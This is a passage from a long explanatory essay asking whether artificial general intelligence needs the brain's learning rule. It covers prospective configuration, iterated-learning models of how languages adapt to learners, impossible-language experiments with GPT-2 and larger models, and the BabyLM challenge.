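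If the brain does approximate backpropagation, current AI systems already use a brain-like learning rule. Someone who thinks these systems still lack something essential would have to look for it in the brain's circuits, its material or the way it gathers experience.

One reason to doubt it is that the match with backpropagation is close only when the nudge is weak, and a weak nudge produces tiny changes in activity. Kerjan's group found that strengths between 0.0002 and 0.1 worked well in a five-layer network, but that the nudge had to be strong enough not to be lost in the computer's rounding errors. Neurons are far noisier than computer arithmetic, so a signal large enough for a GPU to detect could be lost in a brain.

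### If the brain's rule is different

A rule other than backpropagation could be better. In 2024, Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues proposed that the brain learns by prospective configuration. Neurons first settle into the activity that the network should produce after learning, and then the weights change to make that activity permanent, whereas in backpropagation the weights change first and the new activity follows. Predictive coding with a clamped output works by prospective configuration. In the earlier example, the hidden activity moved from 0.5 to 0.79 before either weight changed.

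Their main example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day the bear has an injured ear and hears nothing. It should stop expecting the sound but still expect the smell.

For example, one hidden unit might predict both the sound and the smell, with all weights equal to 1 and a step size of 0.1. Backpropagation passes the sound error back to the hidden unit and weakens the connection from the river. The expected sound falls from 1 to 0.81, but the expected smell also falls, from 1 to 0.90, although the actual smell hasn't changed.

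With prospective configuration, the hidden activity settles at two-thirds. At that level the network would predict too little smell, so the smell connection gets stronger. The expected sound falls to 0.92, and the expected smell only to 0.99. For the same change in sound, the smell changes less than a third as much.

In Song and colleagues' simulations, this reduced interference helped networks learn from few examples, from one example at a time and from changing tasks. It also reproduced some patterns in how people and animals learn. The simulations used small networks, and the closest larger test gave a less favorable result. Kerjan's group found that clamping did about as well as nudging on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 categories, but clearly worse on a low-resolution version of ImageNet. But their form of clamping can move the output only part of the way to the answer.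 They also measured accuracy after many passes through the data, so they didn't test learning from few examples.

The brain's learning rule could also be worse than backpropagation. Hinton, who helped popularise backpropagation and spent decades looking for a version that a brain could use, suggested this in 2023. He argued that GPT-4 knows hundreds of times more than any person, even though language models have at most about a trillion connections and the brain has about 100 trillion. Backpropagation may therefore be better at fitting a lot of knowledge into few connections.

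The comparison isn't entirely fair to the brain. GPT-4 was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and much of the brain handles vision, movement and other work that a list of facts doesn't measure. The brain also has to learn from far less experience per connection. A person has about 100,000 synapses for every second of the first 32 years of life, whereas GPT-3 had fewer weights than tokens of training text. Backpropagation might be better at storing a lot of knowledge in few connections, and the brain's rule might be better at learning from little experience, in which case Song's group and Hinton could both be right.

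### What would show that a brain-like rule is necessary

To show that AGI needs the brain's learning rule, researchers would have to find an ability that general intelligence requires and that a network can learn with the brain's rule but not with backpropagation. The two networks would need the same design and data. The network using backpropagation would also have to fail even with much more data and compute, because otherwise the brain's rule would only be more efficient. Even then, some other rule that no brain uses might be able to learn the ability.

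No published result comes close to this. Backpropagation has matched or beaten the alternatives in the large tests. With prospective configuration, a network learns faster and disrupts less of what it has already learned, but these advantages are on tasks that backpropagation can also learn.

Salvatori and Forasassi's circular network solved 99.3% of a set of hard Sudoku puzzles, which they say feedforward networks, those without loops, can't solve at all. This result doesn't show that the learning rule matters, because the network's success depends on repeating a calculation many times, which comes from the loop in its design. Other researchers have built looped networks that solve Sudoku without predictive coding.

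A direct test would also require knowing the brain's learning rule. Neuroscientists haven't identified it, so experimenters can only compare backpropagation with guesses, and a guess that fails on ImageNet may be wrong about the brain.

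## How languages change to suit the people who learn them

Even without knowing the brain's learning rule, researchers can study what brains learn easily, such as language. Children have a good grasp of their native language before they can ride a bicycle, although nobody teaches them most of its rules. The linguist Noam Chomsky concluded that they are born knowing something about grammar. If he is right, a machine might need similar knowledge built in.

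Other researchers think children find language easy because it changed over generations to suit the way they learn, as words and rules they found hard died out. If so, a learner might need no special machinery for grammar. But language would also be unusually easy to learn, and a machine that mastered it might do worse at subjects that never changed to suit their learners.

### Chomsky's case for an innate grammar

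Chomsky's "poverty of the stimulus" argument is that children hear a limited number of sentences, some with mistakes, yet learn rules that those sentences don't seem to reveal. In *The Darwinian mind of the machine* (2026), van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro give an example from Dutch. Speakers often shorten "dat is" ("that is") to "das", so "dat is goed" ("that is good") becomes "das goed". But they don't shorten it in "ik weet wat dat is" ("I know what that is"), even though the same two words are next to each other. The verb comes at the end of a Dutch subordinate clause, so the two words aren't adjacent in the sentence's structure.

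Parents don't explain this to children. A child also can't conclude that the short form is wrong just because they have never heard it there, since they have never heard most correct sentences either.

Chomsky inferred that children inherit a Universal Grammar, a set of principles that hold across all human languages. Hearing a language lets this grammar develop but doesn't control its content, much as food lets a chicken grow a wing without determining the wing's shape. Chomsky considers many of the principles arbitrary, because different ones would work equally well for communication. Separate groups of people might each have arrived at a useful rule, but an arbitrary rule that all languages share is harder to explain without inheritance.

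Linguists who believe in an innate grammar have changed their minds about what it contains. In the 1980s they described it as a set of detailed principles, with settings that a child chooses by listening. In the 1990s Chomsky reduced the innate grammar to little more than one operation, called Merge, which joins two items into a larger unit.

### The opposite explanation

The anthropologist Terrence Deacon proposed a different answer in his 1997 book *The Symbolic Species*. He attributed children's correct guesses about grammar to the way languages change, and rejected the idea that the guesses are "incredibly prescient." Every child learns a language from people who once had to learn it themselves. If most of them found one form easier than another, they used the easier form more, and the next generation heard it more often. Children today guess correctly because earlier children made the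 same guesses and changed the language to match.

Christiansen and Chater (2008), in *Language as shaped by the brain*, developed this idea at length. They ask why language suits the brain so well, where most linguists had asked why the brain suits language so well. They trace features of language to four kinds of influence, none of them specific to grammar:

- **Thought.** People need to express thoughts made of parts, such as who did what to whom, so sentences have parts too.
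- **Hearing and speaking.** A mouth makes one sound at a time and listeners quickly forget raw sound, so languages use short, distinct units that people can interpret as they arrive.
- **Memory.** English speakers prefer to put long phrases last, as in "John found under his bed the book he had not been able to locate for over two months". Japanese speakers, whose verbs come at the end, prefer to put them first. Both habits reduce what a person has to hold in mind.
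- **Conversation.** A speaker who means that John likes himself can say "John likes himself". If the speaker says "John likes him", listeners assume that "him" is someone else. The linguist Stephen Levinson argues that this assumption gradually hardened into a rule of grammar.

The last example matters because linguists had used the rules for pronouns as evidence of arbitrary, innate principles. If the rules began as sensible assumptions about what speakers mean, they aren't arbitrary. On this view, most universals are tendencies that only some languages share.

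Christiansen and Chater also doubt that a detailed Universal Grammar could have evolved. Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom had argued that natural selection could favour arbitrary rules because speakers need to share the same ones, just as two modems need the same settings. Christiansen and Chater reply that early humans lived in scattered groups whose languages would have diverged. Languages also change much faster than genes, so a rule would disappear before genes could adapt to it. And they think a detailed grammar is too complex to have appeared without natural selection.

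The complexity objection is much weaker against Merge, a single operation that might need only a small biological change. The rest of the argument is also open to dispute. One 2008 commentary (abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography) agrees that languages adapt to brains but argues that no one can rule out language-specific adaptations in advance, and that evidence should settle how genes and culture shaped each other.

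### The transmission bottleneck

In iterated learning, each learner's output becomes the next learner's lesson. The linguist Simon Kirby began simulating this process in the 1990s, and *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) reviews two decades of the work. Researchers designed the simulations mostly to explain compositionality, the property that a phrase's meaning comes from the meanings of its parts. Kirby's example is "cyan pentagon", a phrase that few people have encountered but anyone who knows both words can understand.

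Learners hear only a sample of their language, a limit Kirby calls the bottleneck. Suppose a language has names for 27 scenes, made from three colours, three shapes and three movements, and each learner hears 14 of the names. If the names are unrelated, the learner must invent the other 13. If the names are compositional, with one part for the colour, one for the shape and one for the movement, the learner needs only nine parts. There is about a 1 in 700 chance that 14 random scenes will leave out any of these parts. The unrelated names therefore change in every generation, while the compositional ones can last indefinitely.

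In the simulations, the first learner received random pairs of signals and meanings. Small patterns appeared by accident. The next learner extended them to new cases, so the learner after that received clearer evidence of a pattern. Compositional languages emerged whether the learners were neural networks, programs that stored examples or programs that wrote explicit grammar rules. In one simulation by Henry Brighton, the early grammars were large but covered only some of the meanings, and the later ones were compact and covered them all. Up to a point, giving learners less data made compositionality appear faster.

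Chomsky held that children hear too little language to learn its grammar without innate knowledge, a problem known as the poverty of the stimulus. Willem Zuidema argued in 2003 that this shortage of input gives languages a structure that children can learn from so little. Mathematical results about learning had often assumed that a learner might face any grammar from some large class, but a real child faces only grammars that earlier children managed to learn.

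The learners in these simulations still contribute to the result, because a learner that only memorised would never extend a pattern. The programmers may have built a preference for compositionality into the learning methods without noticing. The variety of methods makes this less likely, but it is hard to say exactly what each one favours.

### Languages for neural networks

In *Evolving Learnable Languages*, Tonkes, Blair and Wiles (1999) searched directly for languages that suit a particular learner. They used two small recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time. One network, the encoder, turned a number between 0 and 1 into a string of up to five symbols from an alphabet of ten. The other, the decoder, had to recover the number from the string.

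Their program started with a random encoder and repeatedly changed its weights at random. It kept a change if the encoder then produced a greater variety of strings and a new, untrained decoder learned them with less error. After 10,000 rounds, the researchers tested the resulting language on 100 new decoders, each trained on only five examples. A decoder passed if its typical error over the whole range was less than about 0.1.

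Over ten repetitions, an average of 48 of the 100 decoders passed, with a range from 20 to 72. The languages used about 36 different strings, so a decoder that had seen five had to infer what most of the others meant. It could do so because the strings had a branching structure. The symbols in a string jointly specified a number, and decoders could interpret familiar symbols in positions where they had never seen them.

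Tonkes and colleagues then changed what the decoder had to do with the number. In one task, it had to give back the same number. In the other, it had to give one of five fixed values, depending on which fifth of the range the number was in. They evolved ten languages for each task and tested all of them on both, using ten training examples:

| Language evolved for | Decoders that learned to return the number | Decoders that learned to return the fixed value |
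|---|---|---|
| Returning the number | 64% | 5% |
| Returning the fixed value | 24% | 60% |

The decoders all had the same design and started with small random weights, so their success depended on how well the language suited the task. The choice of examples could matter just as much. When the task was to produce a sine wave, only 13 of 100 decoders trained on random examples learned it, even with the best of ten languages. The researchers then evolved a language around ten chosen examples. With those ten, 92 of 100 decoders learned the task, compared with 5 when the examples were random. The researchers suggest that children may similarly benefit from hearing a common core of phrases, such as "I want milk".

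The program tested each change to these languages for learnability and discarded the failures, so the languages didn't arise through ordinary transmission. The simulation therefore shows that a simple search can find such languages. The decoders learned by backpropagation, so a language can fit a learner very unlike a brain. Tonkes and colleagues argue that a learner with weak biases can do well if the language exploits those biases. They don't claim that people are general-purpose learners.

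### An experiment with chains of people

Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, tested whether ordinary transmission has the same effect on people. They used the 27 coloured, moving shapes from the example above. They told each participant to learn an "alien" language, showed them names for about half of the shapes, and then asked them to name all 27. The next participant learned from those answers, with a new random half held back.

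Each chain had ten people and began with random names. The participants thought they were copying the language as well as they could. None guessed that they were learning from another participant, and many didn't notice that the test included new scenes.

The languages quickly became easier to learn. Kirby and colleagues measured how much each person's names differed from the previous person's, on a scale from 0 to 1. This error fell by an average of 0.75 between the start and the end of the four chains. Near the end of some chains, participants reproduced every name perfectly, including those they had never seen.

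They managed this partly because the languages lost most of their words. The four chains started with 27 different names and finished with 2, 4, 5 and 4. In one final language, every object moving sideways was "tuge" and every spiralling object was "poi", while bouncing objects had different names for different shapes. A learner could easily work out the rule from half the scenes, but the language no longer had different names for red and blue objects.

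In a second experiment, the researchers removed that shortcut by passing on only one scene, chosen at random, whenever a participant used the same name for several. This stood in for the need to communicate, which normally stops people from using one word for everything. The chains now finished with 16, 12, 12 and 23 names, and the error still fell by 0.43. In one chain, the names came to have three parts, for colour, shape and movement, with one exception ("renana", for a bouncing red circle).

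Structure therefore appeared without anyone designing it, though each experiment had only four chains. The languages became useful only when they had to be expressive as well as easy to learn. The participants were adults who already spoke compositional languages, so they may have expected the alien language to work the same way.

Experiments without words partly address that objection. In *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning* (2017), Cornish, Dale and colleagues asked people to remember and repeat sequences that had no meaning and were not used to communicate. The sequences developed statistical patterns like those of language. Monica Tamariz and Kirby had people copy an abstract drawing in a chain, each person copying the previous person's version. The drawings became simpler when people had to draw from memory, but not when they could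 see the drawing they were copying. Limits on memory can therefore create some structure without any knowledge of grammar.

### How strong a bias has to be

All languages might share a property because people have a strong innate preference for it, or because a slight preference acted on every generation. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out mathematically when each explanation is possible.

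Their learners use Bayes' rule, which combines a prior (how probable the learner considers each language before hearing anything) with the evidence. The prior includes anything that makes one language easier to adopt than another, such as a limited memory or the quirks of a general learning method. It doesn't have to be innate or specific to language.

Take two languages, A and B, which have different words for everything. Learners give A a prior of 0.6. Each learner hears one utterance, and speakers are so unreliable that they use the other language's word 45% of the time. After hearing a word from A, the learner's probability for A is

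(0.6 × 0.55) / (0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.45) ≈ 0.65

After hearing a word from B, it is

(0.6 × 0.45) / (0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.55) ≈ 0.55

The evidence is so weak that A remains the more likely language even when the learner hears a word from B. The outcome then depends on how learners choose between the two languages.

Suppose learners choose a language in proportion to their beliefs, so that a learner who gives A a probability of 0.55 picks it 55% of the time. Someone who learns from a speaker of A then switches to B with a probability of about 0.396, and someone who learns from a speaker of B switches to A with a probability of about 0.594. Because 0.6 × 0.396 = 0.4 × 0.594, the two flows balance when 60% of people speak A, so the long-run share of A speakers is exactly the prior probability of A.

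This holds for any number of languages and almost any amount of noise. If h is a language and d is the data that a learner hears, then

Σ P(h|d) P(d) = Σ P(d|h) P(h) = P(h)

where the sums run over all possible data. Once the languages in a population have the same proportions as the prior, another generation of learning leaves those proportions unchanged.

If learners always pick the more likely language, they pick A in the noisy example whatever they hear. Everyone speaks A from the first learner onwards, so a mild preference of 60 to 40 produces a universal with no exceptions.

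Few real speakers make errors 45% of the time, but the same effect can occur with little noise if the two languages overlap. Say that half of all utterances are the same in both languages and that speakers make errors 5% of the time. An utterance that fits both languages gives the learner no information, so a learner who always picks the likelier one falls back on the prior and picks A. Those who learn from speakers of B switch to A 52.5% of the time, while those who learn from speakers of A switch to B only 2.5% of the time. Griffiths and Kalish's formulas give these long-run results:

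| Errors | Utterances shared by A and B | Prior for A | Share of A if learners choose in proportion | Share of A if they pick the likelier language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | None | 0.6 | 60% | 100% |
| 5% | None | 0.6 | 60% | 50% |
| 5% | Half | 0.6 | 60% | 95% |
| 5% | Half | 0.51 | 51% | 95% |

In the last row, a preference of 51 to 49 is enough for 95% of people to speak A. In the second row, the preference has no effect, because clear evidence overrides it and errors are equally common in both directions.

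Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, applied the model to regular and irregular word forms, with learners who pick the most likely language. They found that some bias towards regularity was necessary but its strength made no difference. Languages became more regular as learners received less data. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* applies this result to Chomsky's argument and concludes that finding a property in every language isn't enough to show that the mind contains a strong constraint.

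The outcome depends on how people choose between the languages they consider possible. If they choose in proportion to how likely they think each one is, languages mirror the prior, weak biases produce only weak tendencies, and the bottleneck has no effect on the long-run result. Griffiths and Kalish note that people often choose this way in learning experiments. Real learners also hear many speakers, which can change the outcome. In *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation*, Smith, Perfors and colleagues (2017) conclude from models and experiments that weak biases can have strong effects, but that the relationship between learners and languages isn't straightforward.

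The same dispute affects which genes could have evolved. Kirby reports a simulation by Bill Thompson and others in which learners inherited their prior and the most successful communicators had the most offspring. Some populations began with no preference between two types of language, and others could learn only one type. In both cases, nearly everyone ended up speaking the same type, with only a very weak innate preference for it. Since a weak preference produced the same language as a strict one, natural selection did not preserve the strict one, and mutations weakened it. When the researchers removed cultural transmission, strict constraints did evolve. This is good evidence against a strong innate grammar only if cultural transmission amplifies weak biases as much in real languages as it did in the simulation.

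### Whether a general learner can master language

If languages have changed to suit people's general abilities, a machine that is good at learning in general should be able to learn a language without a built-in grammar. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro report that Geoffrey Hinton and the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi both claim that large language models refute the idea that people have an innate Universal Grammar, because the models learn language without one.

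Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro defend Chomsky's tradition by comparing the training of a model to evolution rather than to a child's learning. In their account, each change to the weights is a small mutation, the text is the environment, and the finished model corresponds to a newborn child who already has a Universal Grammar. They note that a person would need about 2,855 years of nonstop reading to get through GPT-3's training text. They got that number from ChatGPT, but it is about right for 300 billion tokens at 150 words a minute.

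The comparison with evolution is weak in one respect because backpropagation, unlike mutation, isn't blind. But the amount of text is a serious problem for Piantadosi's and Hinton's argument. A machine that learns grammar from thousands of years' worth of reading doesn't show that a child could learn it from a few years of conversation. It would be fairer to train models on about as many words as a child hears.

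Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro also deny that language models start as blank slates. The transformer's design, which they compare to a genome, favours some kinds of pattern over others. They suggest testing models on constructions that hardly occur in any collection of text but that native speakers still have firm opinions about. A model that had learned only the surface statistics of language should fail this test.

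Other defenders of innate grammar don't expect its principles to appear in every language. Norbert Hornstein and Cedric Boeckx argue that a principle is universal if it belongs to the inherited ability, even when only one language displays it. Christiansen and Chater ask how the full set of principles could have evolved if no community ever spoke a language that used all of them.

This dispute matters less to the question of what AGI requires than it does to linguistics. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro accept that training on enough text might produce something like a Universal Grammar in a machine. If it does, engineers don't have to build one in, even if children are born with one.

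### Whether success at language extends to other subjects

The same theory can support a more pessimistic conclusion about machines. If languages fit human biases, a learner with different biases gets less help from them. And if language is easy to learn because it changed to suit its learners, success at language is weak evidence that a machine can learn subjects that didn't change, such as physics. An irregular verb tends to become regular when generations of children struggle with it, but students' mistakes don't change the laws of motion. Deacon, Kirby, and Christiansen and Chater were explaining how people learn language, so these conclusions about machines go beyond their work.

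The simulation by Tonkes and colleagues gives the pessimistic conclusion some support. Its decoders learned a language well when the task matched the one the language had evolved for, but usually failed when the task changed. Someone who saw only the 64% success rate would have badly overestimated how well the decoders could learn in general.

A machine whose biases differ from people's loses more on some features of language than on others. Putting long phrases at one end of a sentence helps people because their memory is limited. A transformer can look back at every earlier token, so this order helps it little and is one more fact about English it has to learn. But compositionality helps any learner that has to generalise from a sample, and very different kinds of simulated learner have produced it. A machine can therefore benefit from much of the structure in human languages without resembling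 a person.

Where a machine is at a disadvantage, copying the brain's learning rule might not help. Many of the biases that Christiansen and Chater describe come from people's memory, mouths and ears, and conversations. In the terms used earlier, these biases belong to the brain's circuits and its way of gathering experience.

People can still learn physics even though it never adapted to them, and Byrnes made the same point about rocket engineering. So a general learner can master a subject that doesn't suit it, though this may take much longer. Children pick up grammar without lessons, while physics took many generations to discover and still takes years to teach.

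Textbooks, diagrams and notation pass from learner to learner, and teachers replace explanations that confuse their students. A language model that learns physics from text benefits from these improvements. It gets no such help with an undiscovered law, because no one has yet made the evidence easier to learn from.

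## What neural networks show about learning language

If languages have changed to suit the people who learn them, a learner with different biases should benefit less from those changes. Language models let researchers test this. A transformer has no mouth or ears, can look back at every word of a sentence, and learns by backpropagation. If it still learns real languages more easily than languages no human could learn, some of the biases that shaped language don't depend on having a brain.

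Noam Chomsky expected no such preference. In a 2023 newspaper article, he and two colleagues wrote that programs like ChatGPT learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". They cited a single 2020 experiment, in which Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers found that recurrent networks could learn to match verbs with singular and plural nouns even in partly reversed sentences.

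### Building impossible languages

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, made impossible languages by altering English. They started with the BabyLM collection, about 100 million words chosen to resemble what a child hears. They applied one rule to every sentence and trained new copies of GPT-2 small, a 2019 transformer with 124 million weights, on the result. The copies started from random weights, so they knew no English. The rules were of three kinds:

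- Shuffling: one rule put every sentence in a new random order. Another used a fixed order for each sentence length, so it rearranged all seven-token sentences in the same way. Milder rules rearranged tokens only within groups of three, five or ten, or put the even-numbered tokens before the odd-numbered ones.
- Reversal: the rule inserted a marker at a random point, then reversed either the rest of the sentence or the whole of it.
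- Counting: the rule removed the ending from verbs such as "cleans" and put a singular or plural marker four words later. "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" became "He clean his very messy bookshelf S". Many linguists think that no human language could have such a rule, because grammar depends on phrases and not on counting words.

Each kind had a control, which was either plain English or English with the same markers in a natural place.

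The models learned the control languages best, with the lowest perplexity. Randomly shuffled languages were the hardest, followed by those shuffled in a fixed order for each sentence length, then those shuffled within groups, where smaller groups were easier. The reversed languages were much closer to their control in perplexity, and the counting languages almost matched theirs.

Kallini and colleagues examined the counting rules more closely by measuring the surprisal of each marker, which is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the marker. A marker with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one eighth has 3 bits. Surprisal was lowest when the marker came straight after the verb, higher when it came four tokens later, and highest when it came four words later.

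To see how the models did it, the researchers also ran a model on a sentence with a singular subject, replaced part of its internal activity with activity from the plural version, and checked whether it now predicted the plural marker. All three models had learned to carry the information from the subject to the place just before the marker, though the control model learned this sooner.

So a network quite unlike a brain has some bias toward natural language, but it can also learn a rule that linguists consider impossible in a human language, only a little more slowly.

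### Inhuman languages and complicated ones

In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) argue that the two hardest languages are a poor test of Chomsky's claim. In one, every sentence is shuffled at random, so there is no word order to learn. Ten different words have 3.6 million possible orders, and even a perfect learner would predict the sentence badly. In the other, all sentences of the same length are shuffled the same way, so a learner needs a separate rule for each length. Any learner would find this harder than English, with or without human biases. Bowers and Mitchell think the other languages are more informative, and the models learned several of those almost as easily as English.

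This objection works well against random shuffling but less well against shuffling in small groups, which follows one short rule throughout and still slowed the models' learning. Kallini and colleagues explain that result by information locality, which means that words that help predict each other tend to be close together. Shuffling moves these words apart. People plausibly prefer local patterns because their memory fades, but it is less obvious why a transformer would.

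McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026) tested locality separately from complexity in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*. They generated several independent streams of symbols. Within each stream, earlier symbols helped to predict later ones. With two streams, the control language put one after the other, as in a₁a₂a₃b₁b₂b₃. The test language interleaved them, as in a₁b₁a₂b₂a₃b₃, so adjacent symbols never helped to predict each other. Both languages contain the same amount of information, and interleaving more streams puts the useful symbols further apart.

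GPT-2 eventually came within 1% of the best possible score on every language, with up to nine streams. But it took longer to learn the interleaved languages, and the delay generally grew with the distance. DeBERTa, another transformer, fills in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, and it learned both kinds equally easily. McInnerney and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's preference comes from processing text in order, as people do, although the two models also differ in other ways. If they are right, a machine can acquire this human-like bias from its task, without a brain's circuits or learning rule.

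A bias that affects only how fast a language is learned matters less to a developer with plenty of text than to a child. It could still have shaped languages, since children have only a few years to learn one.

### Other languages give conflicting results

Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, extended the test to 12 languages from four families. They trained each model on translations of the same sentences, about 10 million words in English. Within each language, GPT-2 small almost always learned the real version better than its shuffled and reversed versions. The one exception was in Italian, where swapping each pair of neighbouring tokens made no significant difference.

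The boundary between real and impossible languages was less clear in comparisons across languages. Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder for the model than English shuffled in groups of three. A program that sorted real languages from impossible ones by their perplexity scored 0.75, where 1 would be perfect.

Yang and colleagues also tested word orders that people could perhaps learn but that no known language uses, such as "books three the interesting". Models trained on these had slightly lower perplexity than models trained on the original languages, probably because the altered languages followed their new order without exceptions, which made them more predictable. But when the researchers had models choose between a natural phrase and an altered one, those trained on the unused orders chose their own order less reliably. The models therefore appeared to share the human preference on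 the second measure but not on the first.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, found almost no advantage for real languages over altered ones. They trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text in nine languages and compared each language with six altered versions. The real language was easier to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. It was easier than the version with neighbouring words swapped in 8 of 9 languages, but easier than the fully reversed version in only 2 of 9, and likewise for the version with the first and third words swapped.

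The choice of alterations explains part of the disagreement. Most of Yang's were heavy shuffles, while several of Ziv's barely affect how predictable a sentence is. Kallini's group had also found that reversal made little difference. Counting wins ignores the size of each advantage, so it can hide a strong preference in a few cases among many near-ties.

The studies also divided text differently. Kallini and Yang used tokens that can be parts of words, so their shuffles could split "bookshelf" into "books" and "helf". Ziv's group used whole words. Shuffling parts of words damages vocabulary as well as grammar, which could make an impossible language harder to learn than its grammar alone would. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that this and other differences, such as the training settings, could have changed the result, but they argue that a real preference shouldn't disappear when the settings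 change.

Another experiment suggests that the results are fragile. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), GPT-2 small learned a negation rule based on odd and even numbers slightly better than natural English, but its loss on reversed text was 26% higher. Kallini had used the same kind of model and the same collection of text, but the results for reversed languages were close to those for their control.

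Even a slight preference could matter, because the models of language change described earlier show that cultural transmission can, over many generations, turn a small bias into a near-universal pattern if learners choose the likelier language. Ziv and colleagues suggest adding this process to future tests. Their result is evidence against a strong human-like bias in GPT-2, but not against a weak one.

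### Larger models

GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, repeated the test with Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on altered English than on its control:

| Alteration | GPT-2 (0.1 billion weights) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 84% | 92% | 39% |
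| Fixed order for each length | 58% | 37% | 17% |
| Even-numbered tokens first | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| Marker four words after the verb | 33% | 13% | 1% |
| Second part reversed | 10% | 7% | 3% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models rely less on grammar and more on meaning, so they can learn any language that preserves the meaning. At least for large models, this would support Chomsky's claim that language models learn impossible languages as easily as they learn possible ones.

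But size wasn't the only difference. Llama 3.2 had already been trained on about 9 trillion tokens and Qwen2.5 on about 18 trillion before the researchers trained them on the altered text. These models could learn to convert the altered sentences back into English, which is much easier than learning an impossible language from scratch. Within the Qwen family, where the amount of earlier training was the same, the gap for the fixed-order shuffle stayed at about 22% from 0.5 to 7 billion weights and fell only in the largest model. A fair test would train large models from random weights on the impossible language alone.

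### What people can learn

The human side of the comparison is also uncertain. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) notes that raising a child on an impossible language would be deeply unethical, and that adults in laboratory experiments are influenced by the languages they already speak. It proposes using models to investigate where the boundary between possible and impossible languages lies, once researchers trust the models enough.

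That trust is hard to establish without an independent ranking of the languages. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, call Kallini's ordering arbitrary because Kallini doesn't explain how much more impossible one language is than another, for example by counting the linguistic rules each one breaks.

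People may also be able to learn some "impossible" languages. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) point out in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that people in one experiment learned an impossible version of Italian. Those who believe in an innate grammar answer that brain scans showed different regions active for possible and impossible rules, so people may learn the impossible rules as a puzzle, not as a language. Either way, people can learn such rules, so a model's success at learning them doesn't prove that it lacks human biases.

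### How much language a child hears

Children hear about 100 million words by early adolescence, or roughly 21,000 a day for 13 years. Developers train large models on 10 trillion tokens or more, so the ratio is

10^13 / 10^8 = 100,000

A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so counting words instead of tokens reduces the ratio to 75,000. At the usual rate, a child would need almost a million years to hear as many words as such a model reads.

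The ratio leaves out what children see. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a person's senses send the brain about 100 million bits a second, which comes to 2.7 × 10^16 bits over 13 years of 16-hour days. Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens, or 3 × 10^14 bits at about 17 bits a token. By this measure, the child receives about 90 times as much data as the model, though most of the child's data is repetitive. Blind children also learn to speak, so sight can't be the main reason that children need so few words.

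Interaction may matter more. A child can ask for a cup, see whether it arrives and try again. Parents talk about what the child is looking at, and often repeat the child's garbled sentences correctly. During its main training, a model processes text that people wrote for someone else, and has no way to get any of it explained.

Evolution also gives the child a brain that is already good at learning. The genome is too small to hold much knowledge of particular languages, but it could supply an efficient way of learning, or general expectations about grammar.

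Finally, the model learns far more than a child does. Its training text covers many languages, computer code, medicine and law, and speaking English well requires only part of it. The ratio therefore overstates how much text a network needs for grammar. To find out how much it needs, researchers have to train models on about as many words as a child hears.

### The BabyLM challenge

That is the purpose of the BabyLM challenge, a competition that began in 2023. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), competitors train a model on fewer than 100 million words in the "Strict" track and fewer than 10 million in "Strict-Small". Yang and colleagues equate 10 million words with a child's first two to five years. Later rounds added tracks for pictures, other languages, and small models that learn by interacting with a larger one.

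Only some of the text is what a child would hear. It includes conversations with children and film subtitles, but also Wikipedia articles and old books. *BabyBabelLM* (2025), a project that collects such text in many languages, puts the developmentally realistic share of the first collections at 39%.

The organisers test grammar mainly with pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Other tests check whether a model can answer questions about a passage, and whether it generalises from grammatical structure or from superficial cues such as the position of a word.

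A modified transformer won both main tracks in 2023. Its designers, Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, started from an efficient network called LTG-BERT and changed it so that each layer learned which earlier layers to take its input from. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) reports that winning entries based on LTG-BERT outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Many competitors tried to imitate childhood by training their models on simple text first and harder text later. This mostly failed, though a few entries improved slightly.

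Charpentier and Samuel won again in 2024 by changing the training objective. Some language models predict the next word, while others fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Their GPT-BERT trains one network to do both. No entry in the picture track beat the organisers' baseline models. The organisers found that entries using more computation generally did better, partly because competitors can train a model on the same text many times. For 2025 they limited competitors to ten passes through the text.

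In these first two rounds, changes to architecture and training objective worked better than methods modelled on child development. This is evidence against the simple idea that children learn so efficiently because they hear easy sentences first. It isn't strong evidence against learning from a child's experience, because sorting text by difficulty leaves out almost everything about that experience.

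The winning models learned by backpropagation, so a network can learn much of English grammar from as many words as a child hears without a brain-like learning rule. But the models had the advantage of text with spaces between the words, while a child has to find the words in continuous sound. Recognising the better of two sentences is also easier than holding a conversation, which most five-year-olds can do after hearing fewer than 40 million words.

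### Training as evolution

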